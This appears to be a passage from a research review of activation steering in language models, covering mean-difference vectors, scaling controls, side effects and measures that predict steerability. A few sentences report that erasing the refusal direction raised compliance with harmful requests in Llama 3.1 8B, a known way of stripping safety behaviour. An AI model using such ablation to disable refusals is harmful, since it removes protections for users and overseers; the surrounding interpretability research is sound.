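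Later results suggest that the weakness comes more from the mean difference than from adding a vector. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that a trained shift of the activations scored 0.867 on AxBench's concepts in the smaller Gemma model, close to LoRA's 0.914. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that directions from sparse autoencoders, which had scored below the mean difference, can beat the benchmark's simple baselines.

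A fixed vector also doesn't act on a model in the way a prompt does. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, ran the same response with and without a steering prompt and subtracted the activations token by token. The prompt changed some tokens' activations strongly and others hardly at all. They therefore let the strength depend on the activation h itself:

h′ = h + α·max(0, w·h + b)·z.

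Here z is the steering vector, α sets the overall strength, and training chooses z, w and b to imitate successful prompts. This version outperformed existing steering methods and compared favourably with prompting on AxBench. So even if a mean difference has the right direction, adding the same amount of it at every token poorly imitates what the model does when prompted for the concept.

How well steering works also depends on the concept. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested steering on 36 writing traits in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Formal tone, bullet points and capitals for emphasis were among the easiest traits to steer in both models. Rhyme, screenplay format and third-person perspective were among the hardest. Rhyme matters mostly at the ends of lines, where a constant steering vector has no special effect.

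Many steering vectors lost much of their effect when Subbiah and colleagues used them for summaries and emails instead of short questions. For a few traits, such as the style of a tweet, the effect grew. The size of the loss is uncertain because the team used different language model judges and rating scales in the two settings. They also tried four methods of combining up to four vectors, and all four methods weakened each trait and made the text less coherent.

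### Different vectors with the same effect

Even dependable steering doesn't single out one vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a short proof. For a small push, the model's output scores o change almost linearly:

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv.

The Jacobian J is a table of how strongly each output score depends on each number in the activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some nonzero vector v₀, then adding any multiple of v₀ to a steering vector v leaves Jv unchanged, so infinitely many vectors steer the model exactly as v does.

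The proof needs such a v₀ to exist. J has a row for every token in the vocabulary, usually many more rows than the activation has dimensions, so there may be no exact solution. J also changes with the prompt, and the same v₀ would have to work for every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that activations vary mostly along a few dimensions, about 60 of 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. But later layers may respond to other dimensions, and they acknowledge that they did not check this.

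In one study, researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B toward five traits, including formality and truthfulness, and used classifiers to rate the text. Adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector changed the ratings by only 0.12–0.13 standard deviations on average. Steering vectors computed from mean differences and from principal components also produced similar ratings, differing by at most about 0.25 standard deviations, although the cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32.

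These classifiers measure only one trait, and the rest of the output did change. Adding the perpendicular vector at the same length as the steering vector shifted the output scores 85–105% as much as the steering itself had in Qwen, and 54–84% as much in Llama. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that this shift was only 47–73% of the one caused by replacing the steering vector with a random vector, but geometry alone predicts about 71%, because the tips of two perpendicular vectors of equal length are √2 times that length apart. The vectors therefore had similar effects on the measured trait but not on the output as a whole. Two vectors that both failed to change the trait would also pass this test, so the comparison needs unsteered text as a reference.

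Other evidence also suggests that one vector can replace another. For example, text and image vectors both steered Emu3.5 even though they were nearly perpendicular. But this has limits. Among the scrambled directions of Luo and colleagues, those with a higher cosine with the real direction generally had a larger effect (rank correlation 0.94). Steering weakens when the effective part of a vector is replaced, but not when an inert part is added.

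Successful steering is limited evidence of what a vector means. Suppose a model's activation has two numbers, only the first affects the output, and raising it makes the model more honest. Adding (1, 2) or (1, −2) then has the same effect, so the steering results give no reason to call one of them the model's honesty direction. Used as probes, however, the two vectors give the activation (0, 3) scores of 6 and −6, so successful steering can't show that a vector works as a lie detector. Either vector is fine for someone who only wants more honest answers, as long as the second number doesn't affect the output wherever they use it.

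### Does steering get easier in larger models?

Comparing steering across models raises a measurement problem. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) computed directions for concepts such as Paris by subtracting the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about the concept. With a fixed layer and multiplier, the effect of steering grew steadily with size across five Qwen3 models (0.6 to 14 billion parameters), which made steering look like an ability that emerges in larger models.

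But the same multiplier is a different intervention in each model. The length of the raw vector relative to the activation varied between 0.12 and 0.27, with no clear relation to model size. Wu, Zhao and Chen therefore scaled the push to the activation:

h′ = h + c‖h‖d̂.

Here d̂ is the direction scaled to length 1, and ‖h‖ is the typical length of the model's activations at that layer. With c = 0.1, the push has a length of 20 in a model whose activations have length 200, and 5 in a model where they have length 50. This scaling is the second of their four controls:

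1. Choose the layer, the strength and anything else on one set of concepts, and measure the effect on others.
2. Express the strength as a share of the activation's length.
3. Show that the direction raises the probability of the target (Paris) relative to a related control (Tokyo), that the control's own direction does the reverse, and that random directions do neither.
4. Compare the result with scrambled labels or made-up concepts, and report confidence intervals.

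With all four in place, steering still worked in every Qwen3 model, but the trend with model size was no longer statistically significant. The effect grew by 0.31 log-probability units per doubling of model size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.73. At the upper end, the effect would increase by more than 3 units from the smallest model to the largest, so a real trend remains possible.

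The apparent growth required raw units, a fixed layer and strength, and a score based only on the target's probability. Correcting any one of these choices made the trend statistically insignificant. The strength matters because the effect rises and then falls as steering gets stronger. On the development concepts, steering worked best about 80% of the way through every Qwen3 model, but the fixed layer was two-thirds of the way through.

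### A direction that steers but that the model hardly uses

Steering with a direction can work even if the model barely relies on that direction. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a direction for valence, meaning how good or bad something is for the model. The model moves through a text maze, where an unavoidable wind carries it to a tile worth +15 or −15 points. In half of the runs, the model is told the outcome three moves in advance. The direction is the mean difference between the model's activations for good and bad outcomes.

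Li and colleagues pushed Qwen3 4B's activations along this direction by as much as an announcement normally shifts them. This changed 3.8% of the model's moves, while each of eight perpendicular vectors of the same length changed at most 1%. Steering worked by the usual standard, but a real announcement of a bad outcome changed about 41% of moves, and one of a good outcome about 24%. To test whether these larger changes depended on the direction, Li and colleagues removed it from the activations. The difference in behaviour between the two announcements fell only from 0.313 to 0.303. Removing the corresponding directions at three layers reduced a related measure by only 2%. Pushing the activations along the direction could therefore change the model's moves, but its normal response to good and bad news mostly didn't depend on that direction.

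The direction had mixed results as a measure of valence. It transferred well between outcomes reported as numbers and as sentences, keeping at least 87% of its above-chance AUROC. But directions fitted on runs with an announcement kept only 24–55% of their above-chance AUROC on runs without one, even when both kinds of run ended with the same numeric report. If the directions tracked only how good the outcome was, an earlier announcement shouldn't matter. The direction also added little to predictions of the points still to come, accounting for about 3% of the variation in Qwen3 4B.

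After further training on the maze, the direction's contribution to predicting future points rose to 30–38%, and removing the direction at three layers now reduced the difference in behaviour by 19%. The dependence on the announcement persisted. So training can make a model rely more on a direction without making that direction a pure measure of the concept.

Refusal passes the removal test more convincingly, since erasing the direction that Arditi and colleagues found prevented refusals.

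### Side effects on other behaviour

A successful steering vector usually changes other behaviours too. Ong and colleagues steered three models with their validated directions and had a language model rate every response from 1 to 4 for all 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the possible side effects were statistically significant, or roughly 22 to 33 for each direction. The median significant side effect was 0.20–0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random directions.

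About 64% of the variation in these effects followed one pattern, in which responses became either longer and more elaborate or terser. This suggests that directions with different names often share a component that controls how elaborate responses are. A vector for initiative, for example, changed 36 other behaviours in Gemma 3 4B.

The similarity between two directions poorly predicts the side effects of steering. Cosine similarity and its variants explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. One reason is that cosine similarity is symmetric, while side effects often depend on which of the two directions is used for steering. In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs where steering toward each concept significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite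 signs in 18–26% of cases. A low cosine similarity with the refusal direction was no evidence that steering would leave refusal unchanged.

Ong and colleagues forecast many side effects without steering the model. They used ordinary text to learn how a change at the steering layer affects a layer four or five layers later, then applied a probe for each behaviour to the predicted change. For side effects that the method flagged as major, it was right 68–78% of the time about whether the behaviour would increase or decrease. The size of a side effect depended mostly on which behaviour was affected.

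Steering can also harm abilities that nobody checked. Raj chose settings expected to lower accuracy by at most 3 percentage points on three tests of knowledge and reasoning. On new questions, 40 of 55 settings kept both the behavioural effect and the required accuracy. The same settings lowered accuracy by an average of 10 points on school mathematics, which Raj had not used to choose them. That estimate comes from only 64 problems, and for most individual settings the loss was within the margin of error.

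### A minimum causal test

Together, these experiments suggest the least that a study should do before it credits a behavioural change to a particular direction:

1. **Held-out settings.** Choose the layer and strength on one set of inputs and freeze them. Then test new wordings and tasks, including written answers if the claim is about what the model writes, and report how many inputs move the wrong way.
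2. **Matched size.** Give all vectors the same length relative to the activations, or scale them to disturb the model equally on unrelated text.
3. **Random directions.** Use many and report their spread. If none of n random directions beats the real one, the p-value is 1/(n + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 directions and 0.003 for 320. A direction from cases where the concept can't occur is a stronger control, if such cases exist.
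4. **The opposite direction.** Subtracting the vector should reverse the effect. In Qwen3 14B, the anti-sycophancy direction changed the log-odds by 4.23 when added and by −3.90 when subtracted.
5. **Side effects.** Measure behaviours and abilities that played no part in choosing the settings.

A direction that passes steering tests can dependably change the behaviour under the tested conditions. To show that the model relies on that direction, researchers must also test whether removing it weakens the behaviour. If removal has no effect, the result means little unless the same procedure works on a direction known to matter. *PRISM* used the refusal direction for this check. Erasing it raised compliance with harmful requests by 31 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B but by only 3 in Qwen3 32B, so the paper draws no causal conclusion about Qwen.

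## Can one predict which concepts will give a reliable direction?

Steering tests take a lot of work, because one must generate and score new outputs for every combination of layer and strength. Finding the direction already requires computing the pairs' activations, so researchers have looked for measures of these activations that predict how well steering will work. Some predict it well on multiple-choice questions, but the evidence for written answers is weaker. None of these measures is enough on its own to tell whether a concept is hard to steer because of how the model represents it or because the pairs are poor.

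### Directional agreement and separability

Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the mean difference:

agreement = average of (dᵢ·d̄) / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖d̄‖).

For the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1), the mean difference is (2, 0) and the agreement is 0.89. For (1, 3) and (1, −3), the mean difference is (1, 0) and the agreement is only 0.32.

When the differences point in different directions, they partly cancel, which shortens their mean. Braun found that the individual differences were about twice as long as the mean difference for the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If all the differences are equally long, their agreement is about 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and less than 0.25 for the least steerable.

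The measure also depends on the number of pairs, because each difference is part of the mean it is compared with. Even unrelated differences would have an agreement of about 1/√N, which is 0.32 for 10 pairs and 0.06 for 250. A fair comparison between concepts therefore needs the same number of pairs for each.

Separability is the gap between the two sides along the mean difference, in units of their spread. Braun measures it with the discriminability index,

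d′ = (m₊ − m₋) / √((s₊² + s₋²)/2),

where m₊ and m₋ are the average projections of the positive and negative activations, and s₊² and s₋² are their variances. Suppose the scale puts the two averages at 1 and −1. If each side has a standard deviation of 0.65, d′ is 2/0.65, or about 3.1. If the standard deviation is 2, d′ is 1. For bell-shaped distributions, these values correspond to AUROCs of 0.985 and 0.76. Unlike the AUROC, d′ keeps growing once the two sides no longer overlap.

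Agreement depends on how the inputs are paired, but separability doesn't. Suppose the positive answers to two questions have activations of 4 and 10 along the direction, and the negative answers have activations of 2 and 8. Both differences are 2, so the pairs agree perfectly. But d′ is only 0.67, because activations differ by 6 between the questions and by only 2 between the answers to each question.

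Braun and colleagues tested agreement and separability on their 36 behaviours in Llama 2, with 250 pairs and 500 separate test questions per behaviour. Agreement had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the average steering effect and −0.78 with the share of anti-steerable questions. Separability also predicted both outcomes, and its rank correlation with agreement was 0.71.

Part of the first correlation may arise because Braun and colleagues added each mean difference without rescaling it, so behaviours with low agreement were also steered with shorter vectors. This can't as easily explain the result for anti-steerable questions, because a shorter vector usually has a smaller effect, not the opposite one.

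Separability is informative only along a suitable direction. Braun also computed a Fisher discriminant for each behaviour, and it separated the two sides completely even for a less steerable behaviour. He fitted it to 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions and measured separation on the same activations. With more dimensions than activations, some direction will almost always separate the two sides perfectly, even if the labels are random.

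### Signal-to-noise ratio

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested a related measure on newer models:

signal-to-noise ratio = ‖d̄‖² / (V₊ + V₋).

Here V₊ and V₋ are the variances of the positive and negative activations, summed over all dimensions. If the mean difference has length 2 and V₊ and V₋ are both 10, the ratio is 4/20, or 0.2. Unlike d′, the ratio counts variation in every direction, not just along the mean difference.

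They used 38 multiple-choice datasets about personas, truthfulness and safety, and six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Across datasets and layers, the ratio's correlation with steerability was 0.69–0.82, depending on the model. Directional agreement had a nearly as strong correlation, at 0.63–0.82. The ratio's correlation was still 0.74 after they removed average differences between datasets, so it also helps predict which layers of a model will steer best for a given dataset. As in Braun's experiments, a longer mean difference also gives a stronger push, which may account for some of these correlations.

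Bhattarai and Alhanai tested the signal-to-noise ratio on artificial activations, which they generated from a known concept direction and other, randomly active features. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine similarity between the mean difference and the true direction, so it can indicate how well averaging has removed noise. But the other features weren't consistently more active on one side of the pairs, as an unrelated feature might be in real pairs. Such a feature would raise both the agreement and the ratio, so high values are no evidence that a direction represents the named concept.

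### Granularity

Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, asked whether the differences disagree because of the framing or because of the question. For each of 20 concepts, they used five pairs of opposed instructions, each with the same 100 questions, which gave 500 differences. They defined

granularity = γ / A,

where A is the average cosine similarity between any two of the 500 differences, and γ is the average between differences that share a question but have different framings. If γ is 0.6 and A is 0.5, the granularity is 1.2, which means that the direction depends on the question. If both are 0.5, it is 1. It is also 1 if both are 0.1, so granularity doesn't measure how much the differences agree overall.

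Half of the concepts in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model had a granularity below 1. This can happen because A also includes differences that share a framing but not a question. A low granularity can therefore mean that the wording of the instructions has a large effect, rather than that the concept has an especially stable direction.

Robertson and colleagues searched for the best layer and strength for each concept in three models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. They scored written answers from 0 to 100 for expressing the concept and for coherence, and averaged the two scores. Concepts with higher granularity tended to have lower best scores. The correlation was −0.46 over the 60 combinations of concept and model, so granularity accounts for about a fifth of the variation. Within each model, their published values give rank correlations of −0.38, −0.45 and −0.51. Concepts with high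 granularity also tended to need more trials to come within 5% of their best score (correlation 0.44).

There were clear exceptions. In Gemma 3, references to media had the highest granularity, 1.18, but steering toward them still scored 88. Apathy had a granularity of only 0.82 but the lowest steering score, 74. The scoring method may partly explain this, because prompting the same model to be apathetic scored even lower, at 64, mostly for poor coherence. The language model that judged the answers may simply have rated apathetic ones as incoherent.

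### Choosing a layer

These measures also help in choosing which layers to steer. Robertson and colleagues ranked the layers by A, measured at the last token of the prompt, and searched only the top 15. On average, the search then took 8.2 trials instead of 13.7 to come within 5% of the best score, about 40% fewer. Some of this reduction comes from having fewer layers to try. But the final score changed by only 0.16 points on average, so the useful layers were usually among the 15.

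The restriction noticeably lowered the score in 8 of the 60 combinations, by up to 10.8 points. For the Golden Gate Bridge in the smallest model, agreement was highest in early layers, but steering worked best in layers 24 and 25. Robertson and colleagues found that such failures mostly occurred when agreement at the end of the prompt and agreement during the reply varied differently across layers. Searching the best layers by both measures halved the number of failures.

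Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, chose layers by d′ for five behaviours in three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, testing the three layers with the highest d′ and keeping the best one achieved a median of 97% of the improvement from a full search, with 15 test runs instead of 110. For written answers, the median was 90–100%, depending on the tokens used to compute the direction.

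Predictions for individual inputs were less successful. In multiple-choice tests, an activation's position along the mean difference predicted whether steering would succeed on a given question, but only for behaviours with a high d′. For written answers, the relationship was inconsistent.

### Why did one study find no relationship?

Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.045) between separation and steering success across 50 behaviours, including personality traits, writing styles and impersonations of public figures. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, so chance alone doesn't explain the conflict with the multiple-choice studies.

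| Study | Predictor | Measure of success | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braun and colleagues | Directional agreement | Change in preference between two answers | 0.76 |
| Bhattarai and Alhanai | Signal-to-noise ratio | Change in preference per unit of steering strength | 0.69–0.82 |
| Robertson and colleagues | Granularity | Best score for written answers after a search | −0.46 |
| Bas and Novak | Raw gap between the two sides | Score for the trait in written answers | −0.045 |

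The choice of model probably doesn't explain the difference in results, because Bas and Novak used Llama 3.1 8B, the same model in which Bhattarai and Alhanai found a correlation of 0.69. The choice of behaviours may contribute. Steering toward personality traits scored 90.8 out of 100, slightly above prompting, while steering toward public figures scored 51.4, compared with 89.1 for prompting. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can change a model's disposition but can't supply the facts needed to impersonate a public figure such as Marie Curie.

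The most important difference is probably that Bas and Novak didn't divide their predictor, the gap, by the spread of the activations. A gap of 4 gives a d′ of 4 if each side has a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.5 if the standard deviation is 8. They also describe the gap inconsistently, once as a difference between activations and once as a difference between trait scores.

They also measured success by the trait score after steering instead of the change from the unsteered model, so a trait that the model already shows can score well even if steering adds nothing. They steered every behaviour at layer 15 and tested multipliers up to 20, where the quality of the answers collapsed. A longer vector causes this collapse at a lower multiplier, which could hide any advantage of a large gap. Their result is good evidence against using the raw gap as a predictor, but they didn't test agreement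 or d′. Computing those two measures for the same 50 behaviours would show whether the choice of predictor explains the conflict.

### Difficult concepts or poor pairs?

Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction can't approximate how the model represents the behaviour. His main evidence is that behaviours that were hard to steer with one type of prompt were usually hard with the others. Tan and colleagues similarly found that steerability depends mostly on the dataset rather than the model.

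But a dataset represents a concept with a particular set of questions. Braun and colleagues used the same questions for all their prompt types, as Tan and colleagues did for the models they compared. If the questions were ambiguous or covered several behaviours, steering would also fail across prompt types and models. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast pairs may be the cause.

Faulty questions could even produce the correlation between agreement and steering success without harming the vector. If 20% of the labels are wrong in both the pairs and the test questions, the direction stays the same, as with the swapped pairs described earlier, but the agreement falls to 60% of its clean value. And if steering works perfectly, the 20% of test questions with wrong labels will look anti-steerable. Wrong labels are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since crowdworkers found few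 of them in the collection Braun used, while about a third of his test questions were anti-steerable. But ambiguous questions could have a similar effect.

How the pairs are built can also raise agreement without making steering reliable. For the behaviour that ranked 34th of 36 for steerability, a cosine measure of the direction's stability was 0.19 with appended answers and 0.99 with opposed instructions. But for the six least steerable behaviours, vectors from the instructions moved 43% of questions the wrong way, compared with 48% for vectors from appended answers. Agreement can therefore be compared between concepts only if researchers built the pairs in the same way.

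Robertson and colleagues offer a third explanation, that a good direction often exists but researchers test it at the wrong layer or strength. In Gemma 3, the best steering result for 10 of the 20 concepts was at least as good as the average prompting result. This comparison somewhat favours steering, because they chose its settings using the same questions they used to score it.

The results for myopic reward also show that a behaviour's steerability can vary between experiments. Myopic reward was among the nine least steerable behaviours in Braun and colleagues' experiments, which used one layer and one steering strength. When Hundia and colleagues tuned both, steering raised the share of myopic answers from 24% to 98% in Gemma 2 9B. They also used a newer model and different questions, so the tuning may not explain all of the improvement.

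Robertson and colleagues attribute the difficulty of concepts that remain hard after a search to changes in the direction from question to question. In the activations averaged over each reply, the question accounted for 42% of the variation in direction, the framing for 16%, and the combination of the two for 42%. Giving the framings different weights barely changed the steering results, and dropping the least consistent framing made them slightly worse.

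These repairs reused the same pairs, so they don't show how well better pairs would work. Other repairs sometimes helped. For the Golden Gate Bridge in Gemma 3, for example, a few differences were about ten times as long as the rest and dominated the mean. Scaling every difference to the same length before averaging raised the score by 6.5 points.

To separate the effect of the concept from that of the pairs, several people could independently write questions and pairs for the same concepts, and others could check them. Researchers would then compute a direction from each writer's pairs and test it on every writer's questions, tuning the layer and strength each time. If a concept is hard to steer with every writer's pairs, poor pairs are an unlikely explanation. If the results depend strongly on who wrote the pairs, then the choice of pairs affects how well the concept can be steered.

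A second experiment could test whether a difficult concept needs several directions. Researchers would group similar questions and compute a direction for each group. On new questions from that group, they would compare this direction with one computed from the same number of pairs drawn from all groups. If the group's direction steers much better, a single direction is a poor approximation for that concept. If it steers no better, and different framings of the same question also give inconsistent results, noisy pairs are a more likely cause of the difficulty.
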